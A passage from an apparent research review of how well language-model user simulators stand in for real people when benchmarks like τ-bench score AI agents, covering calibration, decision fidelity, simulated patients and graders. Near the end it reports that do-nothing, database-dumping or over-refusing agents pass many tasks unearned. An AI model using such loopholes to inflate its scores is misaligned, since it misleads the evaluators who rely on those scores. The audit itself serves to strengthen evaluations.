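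Kantharuban and Mueller's labels show the opposite. In their data, people caused about 21% of failures, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT 5.4 Mini, playing the user with the standard prompt, caused 35% and 29%. The two studies used different agents and labelling methods. Another likely reason for the difference is that Zhou and colleagues had already discarded participants who played their role badly, who are the people most likely to cause a failure.

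### Changing only the user model

Before involving people, Seshadri and colleagues tested how much the score depends on which language model plays the user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four user models. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lowest and highest scores are nearly 9 points apart. Scores with the two Claude models had standard deviations of 3.3 and 3.5 points across runs, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers add that newer models may have seen the published tasks during training, which could make them better at playing the customer without making them more realistic.

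Newer agents' scores still depend on the simulated user. In *UserProxyBench*, the same GPT-5.5 agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across simulated users. Many gaps between agents on a leaderboard are no larger than that 15-point range, so two τ-bench scores are hard to compare unless the same model played the user in both.

### Too high or too low?

The two τ-bench studies disagree less than they seem. Across its 18 tasks, the smaller study also found a higher average success rate in simulation (50.0%) than with people in the United States (45.2%). An overall average from simulation can be too high even if the results for some tasks are too low.

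We can't infer much about the whole benchmark from that 5-point gap, however. The simulated average had to be 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks with simulated scores of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. With the same models as agent and user, the average over all 115 shop tasks was 67.8%.

Choosing tasks by their simulated success rate also affects the results on the hardest ones. Suppose the agent's long-run success rate on a task is 30% with the simulated user. It still has about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% level. In further runs the agent would succeed about 30% of the time, even if real people behaved exactly like the simulated user. This is regression to the mean, in which tasks selected for extreme results tend to give less extreme ones when they are run again. It makes simulation appear to underestimate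 success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on the easiest.

A simple calculation suggests how much this might explain. If every long-run success rate between 0 and 100% were equally common among tasks, a task with c successes in five runs would have an expected rate of:

(c + 1) / (5 + 2)

For c = 0 this is 1/7, or 14%, and for c = 3 it is 4/7, or 57%. On that assumption, regression to the mean accounts for about 14 of the 31 points at the hardest level, but only 3 of the 21 points at the 60% level. If more tasks have long-run rates close to 0 or 100%, as τ-bench's pass^8 results suggest, regression to the mean explains less of the gap on the hardest tasks. Some of the underestimation there is therefore probably real. The overestimation on moderately difficult tasks needs another explanation, but each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of it.

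The levels were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to limit its politeness and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level. The new prompt and fresh random sampling both contributed, but we can't tell from the rerun how much each mattered.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They used the same calibration measure but defined a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all 31 simulators. With three runs per simulator, that average is based on 93 runs per task instead of five.

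The choice of simulator can also determine whether an agent's score is too high or too low. Kantharuban and Mueller measured a success rate of 61% with real people. With simulated users given the standard prompt, the same agent scored 70% when GPT 5.4 Mini played the user and 40% when either Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. The general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested inflated scores more often than they lowered them, but a team can't assume that its own simulator inflates scores.

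### How closely people match other people

Success rates also differ between groups of real people. When Zhou and colleagues compared their three groups of participants, the calibration error was 8.1 points. Each group had 165 conversations spread over five levels of difficulty, about 33 per level. A success rate based on 33 conversations typically differs from its long-run value by about 8 points, so chance alone could produce an error of this size.

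Among the simulators in the study's main results, GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error, at 9.6 points. In the full results for all 31 simulators, the three with lower errors were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (8.1 points), Gemini 2.5 Flash (8.6) and Qwen3-Next-80B (8.7). These figures vary by one to two points depending on which group of people serves as the reference. On this measure, then, the experiment can't distinguish the best simulators from another group of people. A calibration error of 15 points should likewise be compared with the error that two groups of people would produce, not with zero.

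Calibration error also limits how wrong an overall score can be. An average of absolute gaps is never smaller than the gap between the averages, so the agent's overall success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been within about 8 points of its rate with people. For the same reason, the simulator that produced the 77.8% must have had a calibration error of at least 14 points.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved this without sounding like a customer. It ranked 28th of the 31 simulators on the study's overall index of resemblance to people, even though that index includes calibration.

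Attempts to make simulated users more lifelike have had mixed effects on calibration. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5-mini, telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

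Kantharuban and Mueller saw a similar result with PPol, an existing method that searches for realistic personas. PPol made conversations with GPT 5.4 Mini much harder for a language-model judge to tell from real ones, but the agent's success rate fell from 70% to 39%. The agent's success rate with real people was 61%, so the more lifelike simulator gave a less accurate estimate.

Giving the simulated user a nationality was no more dependable. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it a typical first name and a home city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyan participants and hardly changed for Nigerian participants. Some of these changes may be noise, because the researchers also sorted the tasks into new levels each time.

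### People playing a part

The people in both τ-bench studies were playing customers. Someone paid to return Mei Davis's water bottle doesn't own the bottle and won't lose money if the refund fails. Participants may be calmer than real customers, or care less about details. They had also read an instruction that spelled out what they wanted, which many real customers work out only as they go. The 63.6% is therefore a better estimate of how the agent would do with real customers than a simulated score is, but it doesn't measure that directly.

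In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead started with people who had their own aims. They selected 1,000 conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, covering 16 domains such as health, job applications, travel and songwriting. A language model summarised each user's aim, and seven simulators then pursued the same aims in conversations with GPT-4o-mini. One simulator was UserLM, and the other six were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each tested with both a generic persona and a task-specific one.

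Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. The six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, and UserLM wrote 90. The prompted simulators also disclosed more about themselves and gave the chatbot much more positive feedback. The total variation distance between the kinds of feedback simulated and real users gave was 45 points for both versions of GPT-4o-mini, between 25 and 28 for the other prompted simulators, and 7 for UserLM. Simulators given specific personas disclosed even more personal information, and GPT-5.2's difference from real users rose from 58 to 91.5 points.

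Differences in grammar and spelling were less consistent across models. A rule-based checker found an error rate of 9.2 for real users, between 2 and 3 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3, and 9.9 for GPT-5.2 with a generic persona. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that simulated users make fewer errors than real people.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. The real users had talked to older chatbots, which may account for some of the differences. The comparison also included only conversations in which the user stayed for at least four turns, so people who gave up sooner are missing. UserLM had an advantage because its training data came from one of the two collections. Nobody scored whether the users got what they wanted, so the results show a gap in behaviour but not how large an error it would cause in a chatbot's score.

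### Simulated patients

The gap in outcomes between real people and simulated users was larger in a medical study than on τ-bench. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom one or two of ten written scenarios describing symptoms a patient might have at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might have caused the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult.

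They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, for a total of 300 conversations. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

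People who used a language model chose the right action no more often than those who used their normal sources, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. Simulated patients chose the right action about as often as the models did on their own. A developer relying on simulated patients would have missed the main finding, that the benefit of the model's knowledge was lost when real people talked to it.

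In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the person never mentioned any further symptoms. People also often left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had suggested it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants named one.

The simulated patient also had more influence on the score than the simulated customer in τ-bench, because it gave the final answer and its own medical knowledge could raise the score directly. The prompt described the patient as having no medical knowledge, but that doesn't remove what the model has learned.

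Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulation could at least identify the scenarios that people would find difficult. They ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of the combinations, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never. Such near-deterministic behaviour hides differences in how often real users succeed.

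The researchers then fitted a straight line predicting people's accuracy from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that an extra 10 points in simulation went with an extra 10 points among people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, which gives no sign of a relationship. For the choice of action, they were between 0.20 and 0.33, and they were low partly because the simulated scores were all-or-nothing. If every simulated score were 0 or 100%, a slope of 0.33 would mean that people did 33 points better on the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. A difference that large would be useful to know about, but with ten scenarios per model the estimates are very uncertain.

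The participants were again acting out written scenarios, without the fear or pain of a real illness. The models date from 2024. The researchers added the simulated patients after registering their plan for the human study, and they used only one model as the patient, so another might have matched the participants more closely.

### Comparing several agents

In each τ-bench study, people talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues also ran five of their simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but no people talked to it. The studies can therefore show errors in one agent's score but not in comparisons between agents.

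In the *InteractiveWorld* benchmark (2026), an assistant tells the user what to do and the user carries it out. In a small test, three people replaced the simulated user on 36 tasks. Four assistants had average success rates of 42.6%, 27.8%, 25.9% and 21.3% across the three people, and the paper reports similar rates with simulated users. For an assistant based on Fable 5.1, the simulated user's results matched the people's about as well as the people's results matched one another's.

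With 108 human conversations per assistant, the margin on the highest rate is about 9 points either way, so the test could easily miss a gap as large as the one GPT 5.4 Mini produced on τ-bench. The assistants in second and third place are also too close for the test to rank. Still, a small gap is plausible here, because a user who only follows instructions makes fewer decisions about what to reveal and when to object, and simulated customers and patients differed most from people in those decisions.

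## Whether simulated users react to the agent as real users do

In both τ-bench studies, people followed instructions that specified what they wanted. The person playing Mia Li can turn down a particular offer but can't lose interest in flying. Outside a test, users often do lose interest. A shopper may buy nothing, and someone whose phone shows a suggestion to schedule a meeting may ignore it. Developers of agents that sell, recommend or volunteer help often want to measure whether the user accepts.

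A simulated user can sound like a person without making decisions like one. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, calls a match in style, such as message length and politeness, "communicative fidelity". A simulated user has "decision fidelity" if its willingness, hesitation and resistance develop as they do in real users facing choices with real consequences.

How much a simulated user's wrong decision matters depends on the reward. In the earlier example, simulated users accepted an offer 75% of the time instead of 70%, which added only one point to the score because the agent often succeeded after an objection too. If acceptance counts as success, the same error adds five points. An error in the simulated users' style affects such a score only if it changes the agent's behavior.

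User simulators can score well on tests even when they make bad decisions. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told some simulated users to approve an agent's work despite errors or missing requirements. These users got better combined scores than the normal ones on tests from three earlier studies.

### Real customers who could say no

Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent at a Chinese matchmaking service and parents seeking a partner for an adult child. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen cut each of these conversations at the first payment so that later service messages couldn't give away the outcome.

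The main experiment used 374 of these conversations, about half of them with buyers:

1. Choose points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages.
2. At each point, give a language model (Claude) the real conversation so far and the customer's profile, and ask it to write the customer's next message.
3. Have a language model label the real next message and the simulated one with a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
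4. Subtract the real stage from the simulated one, and average the results within each conversation.

The simulator and the real customer thus continue the same history, and one instrument labels both messages. If the labeller reads too much interest into everything said at a certain point, that error cancels in the subtraction. The bias D and the contrast Δ between the two groups are:

D = stage of simulated message − stage of real message

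Δ = average D for non-buyers − average D for buyers

D averaged +0.40 for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers. Δ was +0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.46). Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The share of messages at the "considering" stage rose from 21.9% in real conversations to 40.1% in simulated ones. The share at the "deciding" stage was 4.3% in both, so the simulator replaced refusals with interest, not with purchases. For example, where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

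The average error for buyers is small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Simulated buyers were more interested than real buyers by 0.20 stages at the 30% point and 0.28 stages at the 60% point. At the 90% point, when real buyers were close to paying, simulated buyers were less interested than them by 0.20 stages.

Chen also sorted 595 of the comparisons by what the agent had just done. The table leaves out small talk, which had only 19 comparisons.

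| Agent's last move | Comparisons | Resisting: real, simulated | Deliberating: real, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 85 | 10.6%, 2.4% | 3.5%, 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 161 | 11.8%, 5.6% | 45.3%, 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 169 | 18.9%, 10.7% | 41.4%, 52.1% |
| Answer to an objection | 94 | 31.9%, 29.8% | 26.6%, 43.6% |
| Reassurance | 67 | 40.3%, 29.9% | 13.4%, 14.9% |

After a pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time and real ones 45%. An agent that pitches often would therefore seem to arouse more interest than it does, and an agent trained on these reactions could learn to pitch too much. The agent's score would be too high if it rewarded keeping the customer interested, but might not be if it rewarded payment, since the extra deliberation may never lead to a simulated purchase.

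The experiment can't settle that, because it tests one simulated message at a time and starts each comparison from real conversation history. In a full simulated conversation, an overly interested reply would prompt a different response from the agent, and the errors might grow or cancel out. The method also can't test walking away, the behaviour in the paper's title, because every comparison needs a real message and a customer who has left doesn't write one.

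### The prompt that seemed to fail

As a remedy, Chen added an instruction telling the simulator that real parents are not always cooperative, that they may stall, change the subject or not answer, and that it should not feign interest out of politeness. On 200 conversations, the bias for non-buyers fell from +0.40 to +0.10, and the shortfall in their resistance shrank from 11.6 points to 1.7. But the bias for buyers also fell, from +0.09 to −0.19, so Δ was still +0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the model had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be.

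This conclusion is doubtful, because even a perfect simulator would have a positive Δ. Whether a customer buys becomes known only after the reaction, and the reaction helps determine it. Suppose that at some point in a conversation 30% of customers resist (stage 0) and 70% consider buying (stage 3), and nothing in the history or profile shows which a given customer will do. Later, 10% of those who resisted buy, as do 40% of those who considered it. A perfect simulator resists 30% of the time, whoever the customer turns out to be, so its average stage is 2.10:

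| Group | Share of customers | Real average stage | Simulated average stage | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers | 69% | 1.83 | 2.10 | +0.27 |
| Buyers | 31% | 2.71 | 2.10 | −0.61 |

Δ is 0.88 even though the simulator makes no error, because the simulator has no information about the future. A perfect simulator's D must average zero over all customers, as it does here (0.69 × 0.27 − 0.31 × 0.61 ≈ 0).

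Buyers made up 28% of Chen's 2,790 conversations. Weighting the two groups by size gives an average bias of about +0.31 for the original simulator and +0.02 with the added instruction. The original simulator showed too much interest on average, which foresight can't explain. The instruction removed nearly all of this average error. The simulator was still slightly too warm for non-buyers and slightly too cold for buyers, but a perfect simulator would also show that pattern.

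The instructed simulator may still be wrong in particular situations, since customers who are too cold in one situation and too warm in another can average out to zero. Grouping the messages by what came before them, such as how curt the customer had been or what the agent had just done, could reveal such errors. Chen published the breakdown by the agent's last move only for the original simulator.

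Forcing Δ to zero could even do harm, because the simulator would need to know in advance who buys. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with an example in which an agent recommends one of two items. Users buy one item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the other 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each item equally often, so half of its logged conversations ended in a purchase. If a simulator is trained to follow a label for the final outcome, and half the labels are set to "buys", its simulated users will buy half the time whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always recommends the better item would succeed with 80% of real users but still score 50% in simulation.

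Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend fixing only what is true of the user before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting the user's state change from turn to turn. *IB-RL* (2026), a study of agents for telephone sales, uses a similar simulator. It plays someone who receives an unexpected call about a car, and it keeps a running record of that person's willingness, trust and patience. Specific, credible answers make the user more willing to continue, while evasion and pressure reduce the user's interest. These rules are the prompt writers' assumptions. A comparison like Chen's could check them against real calls by grouping the messages according to the agent's last move.

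The original simulator's excess interest does not seem specific to one model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the simulator, Δ was +0.33, and the bias was again much larger for non-buyers (+0.43) than for buyers (+0.10). When DeepSeek labelled 150 conversations, the bias was larger than before for both groups. No person has checked the labels, however, and both labellers might mistake a curt message for a refusal. The study has a single author and covers a single service, in a culture where, as Chen notes, parents often refuse indirectly. The bias may well be larger or smaller for people buying software or insurance.

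### A good shopping assistant and a bad one

Chen's customers all talked to the same agent, so their conversations can't show how users react when the agent changes. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied the agent, using two assistants that recommend clothes and shoes. The good one was helpful and had a sound search function. The bad one had a weaker search function and was prompted to misread keywords subtly, dwell on the least important requirement, insert fun facts and repeat questions the user had already answered.

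The Google team paid 897 people to shop with the assistants in 4,146 conversations. The team randomly assigned 80% of the tasks to the good assistant and the rest to the bad one. Participants didn't know that there were two, according to a blog post by Meshi and Goldman (2026), also titled *ConvApparel*. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn.

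People reported frustration more often with the bad assistant than with the good one (16% versus 6%) and satisfaction less often (23% versus 38%). The effect on their decisions was less clear, because acceptance of recommendations was 10.8% lower with the bad assistant but the difference was not statistically significant. A simulator that matches people's frustration may therefore still exaggerate how many sales a bad assistant loses.

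The researchers then built three simulators with Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to quit if annoyed. The second also saw the three most similar human conversations at every turn. They trained the third on the human conversations. In the main test, the second and third simulators had access only to conversations with the good assistant, and then talked to the bad one. This tested whether they would behave like the people who had talked to the bad assistant.

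The researchers compared behaviour using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives this distance between each simulator and the people who used the bad assistant. For scale, its second column gives the distance between two separate groups of 300 human conversations with the good assistant.

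| Behaviour | People and other people | Prompt only | With examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.033 | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written | 0.045 | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Criticising an item | 0.025 | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.029 | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.095 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |

Human data helped, even though it came from a different assistant. Compared with the prompted simulator, the one given examples was closer to people on 10 of the study's 11 measures, and the trained one was closer on 9. According to the paper's text, examples generalised better than training, but in its published figures the trained simulator is closer to people than the one given examples on 8 of the 11 measures. On acceptance, the trained simulator matched people as closely as one could hope.

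All three simulators were far off in how many turns they took before ending a conversation, although when to stop is one of the simplest decisions a user makes. Most human conversations ended within three turns, and those with the bad assistant ended slightly sooner.

Meshi and colleagues also report that the two simulators with human data became more frustrated with the bad assistant, while Meshi and Goldman describe the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient. This evidence is weaker because a language model judged the simulated users' frustration from the transcripts, and its ratings of real conversations correlated at only 0.17 with participants' own reports. Human judges did no better (0.12). The model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. It was more dependable when judging whether a user had accepted a recommendation, and agreed well with human judges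 on this.

The same study shows that a simulator can also decide like a human without sounding like one. A detector trained to recognise simulated conversations gave those from all three kinds of simulator an average probability of 0.4% of being human. The trained simulator was still recognisable by its choice of words, but it accepted recommendations about as often as people did.

The shoppers in the experiment received a wage and bought nothing, so accepting a pair of shoes cost them no money. Chen's data include real payments but only one agent. Neither study shows how paying customers would react to a different agent.

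### Assistants that make the first move

Simulated decisions matter even more when an assistant offers help that nobody requested, such as proposing to add a meeting to the calendar after reading an email about it. If the reward depends on whether the user agrees, the simulator's answer determines nearly the whole score.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated phone with 143 tasks. The assistant watches the user work in apps such as email and messaging, and either waits or makes a proposal, which it carries out only if the user accepts. In the formal description, an accepted proposal earns +1, a rejected one −1 and anything else 0, with a separate reward of 1 at the end if the user's goals are met. The user's answer also affects the final reward, because the assistant can't act without permission.

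A language model plays the user, with an instruction to be strict and to reject proposals that are vague, misread the situation or need something the apps can't do. How strict it is in practice depends on the model. In a test on 50 of the tasks, two of the assistants had these results:

| Model playing the user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals accepted | Gemini 3 Flash's proposals accepted | Claude 4.5 Sonnet's task success | Gemini 3 Flash's task success |
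|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 68.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 32.9% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% | 74.6% | 36.5% | 44.5% |

In the experiment by Nathani and colleagues, the same assistant had the most proposals accepted with all three user models, but the order of the assistants by task success changed. Their statement that the order stayed the same is therefore wrong for task success. Claude led Gemini by 10.5 points with GPT-5-mini as the user and trailed it by 8 with Qwen. Both gaps are about three times their standard error, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. No real people took part, so the experiment can't show which simulated user is strict enough.

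In Proactivity-Gym, which Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) describe in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, fixed rules decide whether the simulated user approves, declines or defers each request. A language model puts the decision into words but can't change it. The decision depends on the assistant's proposed action, the simulated time, earlier decisions, the user's current trust and which of three personas the user has. One persona wants to approve every change, while another lets the assistant make certain purchases without asking.

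With fixed rules, the same request in the same situation always gets the same answer, and anyone can read the rule behind it. Replacing the language model changes the simulated user's wording but not its permissions. However, the rules are still a guess about people, and they leave out the variation among users who face the same proposal. If 60% of real users would accept something, a rule must either always accept it or never accept it, unless the personas happen to divide in the right proportions. A language model can vary its answers and respond to a proposal that the rule writers didn't foresee, whereas Proactivity-Gym gives no permission for an action it doesn't recognise.

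A study with 30 people suggests that either kind of simulator needs to account for whether help competes with the user's work and how the assistant has behaved before, as well as whether the help is correct. Participants read scenarios and said whether they would accept the help. Only 26.7% of answers favoured correct help that competed with the user's ongoing work, while 97.8% favoured help prepared overnight, even though it needed corrections in the morning. A simulated user that considers only correctness would get both cases wrong. On a five-point scale, average trust fell by 1.86 points when an assistant went from respecting the user's wishes about approval to overstepping them, and rose by only 1.27 after the reverse change. The participants were students and professionals familiar with language models, and they were judging stories rather than interruptions to their own work. Oh and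 colleagues did not compare their rules' decisions with the participants' answers.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which trains assistants to offer help in line with users' preferences, uses simulated results only to check whether the method is plausible, not to estimate its real benefit. It also includes a study in which people rate the assistant.

### What a wrong acceptance rate does to the reward

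Suppose an accepted proposal earns +1, a rejected one earns −0.5, and staying silent earns 0. If users accept a share a of the proposals, the average reward per proposal is:

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−0.5) = 1.5a − 0.5

With simulated users who accept 60% of proposals, the assistant earns an average reward of +0.40 per proposal, but if real users accept only 30%, it earns −0.05 and would do better to make no proposals. The simulated score would then be wrong in sign as well as size. Proposals are worth making only if users accept more than a third of them, and each 10-point error in the acceptance rate changes the average reward by 0.15.

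The penalty for rejected proposals also affects the score. Nathani and colleagues' design gives +1 for an accepted proposal and −1 for a rejected one, so the break-even acceptance rate is 50%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals would average +0.60 with Qwen as the user and about −0.01 with Claude as the user. These averages count every proposal that wasn't accepted as a rejection, but some proposals earn 0 because the user ignores them and reads the email first. With GPT-5-mini as the user, this happened to 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 74.7% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

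### Checking predictions against logged decisions

A company whose assistant is already in use has a record of proposals and of what people did with them. It can use this record to check whether the simulated user's acceptance rates are right. For each logged proposal, it gives the simulator the real history up to that point and samples an answer, say, 20 times. The share of acceptances is the predicted probability, p. It then groups proposals with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with the share that real users accepted. The result is called a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 1,000 proposals:

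| Proposals | Predicted acceptance | Real acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% | 15% |
| 400 | 60% | 30% |
| 300 | 90% | 45% |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 30% |

This simulator correctly predicts which proposals people like better, but it predicts twice as many acceptances as people actually make. It would produce the same error as in the reward example.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, sums up the predictions in one number:

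Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the real user accepted and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. For a group with prediction p and real acceptance rate r, the score works out as:

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The left-hand term is the calibration error. The right-hand term comes from differences between users within the group, which remain even if the predicted rate for the group is exactly right. The three groups score 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, for an average of 0.30. Always predicting 30% would do better, scoring 0.21, even though the simulator predicts higher rates for more popular proposals. Halving every prediction would lower the simulator's score to about 0.20, but the company should test that correction on decisions it didn't use to find it.

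The Brier score also doesn't reward a simulator for always giving the most likely reaction. If 55% of people accept a proposal, a simulator that always accepts scores 0.45, which is worse than the score of about 0.25 for a prediction of 55%. But the company needs to sample the simulator repeatedly. A single yes or no from a simulator that accepts 55% of the time would score 0.495 on average, worse than always saying yes. If the prediction is the share of yeses in 20 samples, the average score falls to about 0.26.

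Comparing assistants requires a separate table for each kind of proposal, because errors can cancel in an overall table. The simulator might overestimate acceptance of pushy proposals and underestimate it for tentative ones. The overall table could then look accurate even though the pushier assistant won the comparison unfairly. Chen's breakdown showed a similar difference, with a large error after sales pitches and hardly any error in deliberation after neutral questions.

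Logs also cover only what the old assistant did. If it made proposals only in the evening, the company can't learn from the logs how people would answer during work, when Oh and colleagues' participants turned down most of the help. To find out, the company would have to let the assistant make a small share of its proposals at other times, chosen at random, and record the answers.

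## Who decides that the conversation succeeded

A score can mislead even if the simulated user accepts, objects and leaves exactly as often as real customers do, because the grader that turns each finished conversation into a reward may measure the wrong thing. In τ-bench, the grader is a fixed check of the final database. Developers can also ask the simulated user for a rating or have a separate language model grade the conversation.

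### Three graders and a forbidden refund

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids. The table shows how each grader would probably treat four possible responses.

| What the agent does | Fixed check | Simulated user's rating | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains the rule | Pass | Low or middling | Pass, if it has the policy |
| Never replies | Pass | Low | Probably fail |
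| Pays the refund | Fail | High | Fail, if it has the policy |
| Promises the refund but doesn't pay it | Pass | High | Fail, if it has the policy or the tool calls |

Here the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that says nothing or makes a false promise passes the fixed check, as does one that properly refuses. The check is much better at catching a wrong item or payment method, which a reader could easily miss.

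The simulated user sees its instruction and the agent's messages, but not the policy or the tool calls. It can therefore report whether it got what it wanted, but not whether the agent should have provided it.

A separate model's verdict depends on what the developer gives it, which can include the messages, the tool calls and the policy. The model must also infer from the text how the customer felt.

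### When people and the check disagree

The people who played customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also reported whether the agent had completed their task. They could answer that it had partly succeeded, or that it had refused because of a policy and explained this clearly. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

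Since 63.6% of the 495 conversations passed, these figures imply that the person's verdict differed from the check's in roughly 230 of them, or 47%. Two unrelated verdicts with the same overall rates would differ about 45% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues treated policy refusals as a separate category, Cramér's V was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). Part of this weak relationship comes from the refusals, 81% of which passed the check. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were nearly the same whether the conversation passed or failed.

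The check is therefore a poor measure of satisfaction, but the participants aren't necessarily right about success either. A participant might approve of a conversation that the check wrongly failed, because the answer key was wrong or the agent found another acceptable solution. But the agent might also have broken the policy in the customer's favour, or charged the wrong card without the participant noticing. Wrong details of this kind were common in the smaller τ-bench study with real people. The 70.6% combines all these cases. When a participant disapproves of a conversation that passed the check, the disagreement is just as ambiguous, because a customer may feel that the agent failed when it correctly refused a request.

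Zhou and colleagues also had language models fill in the questionnaire. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. It rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale, but task completion 0.15 points lower. According to the paper, people and models rated the same conversations, so the difference comes from the grading alone. A simulated user might be even more generous when rating its own, easier conversation.

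People rated only one agent, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.1 overrates all agents equally. Of the 31 models, Claude 3 Haiku, one of the older ones, had the smallest average error, about 22% of the scale. Even a small average error would be weak evidence of good judgement, because a grader can achieve one by giving every conversation the same typical rating.

### What audits found in τ-bench

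Faults in τ-bench itself probably cause some of the disagreement. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten benchmarks and found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. In the tasks it passes, the correct result is an unchanged database and the answer key requires no text, so both parts of the reward are 1. Its airline score is higher than gpt-4o's original 35%. Because the agent's behavior never varies, its pass^8 on those tasks is also 38%.

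An agent that prints the entire database passes a few more tasks, bringing the totals to 40% and 9.6%, because some answer keys require only a trivial piece of text, such as the digit 4.

An agent can therefore score 38% on the airline tasks without any ability, and one that refuses too readily has an advantage. Not every airline score is 38 points too high, though, since a good agent also passes the tasks that an agent without ability can pass, and for the right reason. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of such trivial agents as a baseline. Replacing the fixed check with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the judge model accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks that have no answer.

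In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues credited τ-bench with manually verified answer keys. Five months later, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *SABER* that some keys broke the benchmark's own rules. One shop key has the agent exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. An airline key has the agent give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy says to change or cancel the reservation first, which this passenger doesn't want. An agent that follows the policy fails both tasks. The team released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified.

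Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, interprets the certificate rule differently. The policy allows a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", which might state a condition or just describe the usual order of events. Cao therefore considers a key that awards the certificate one of two defensible answers. Passengers with basic economy tickets like Mia Li's can change their cabin but not their flights, and the policy also doesn't settle whether an agent may upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights.

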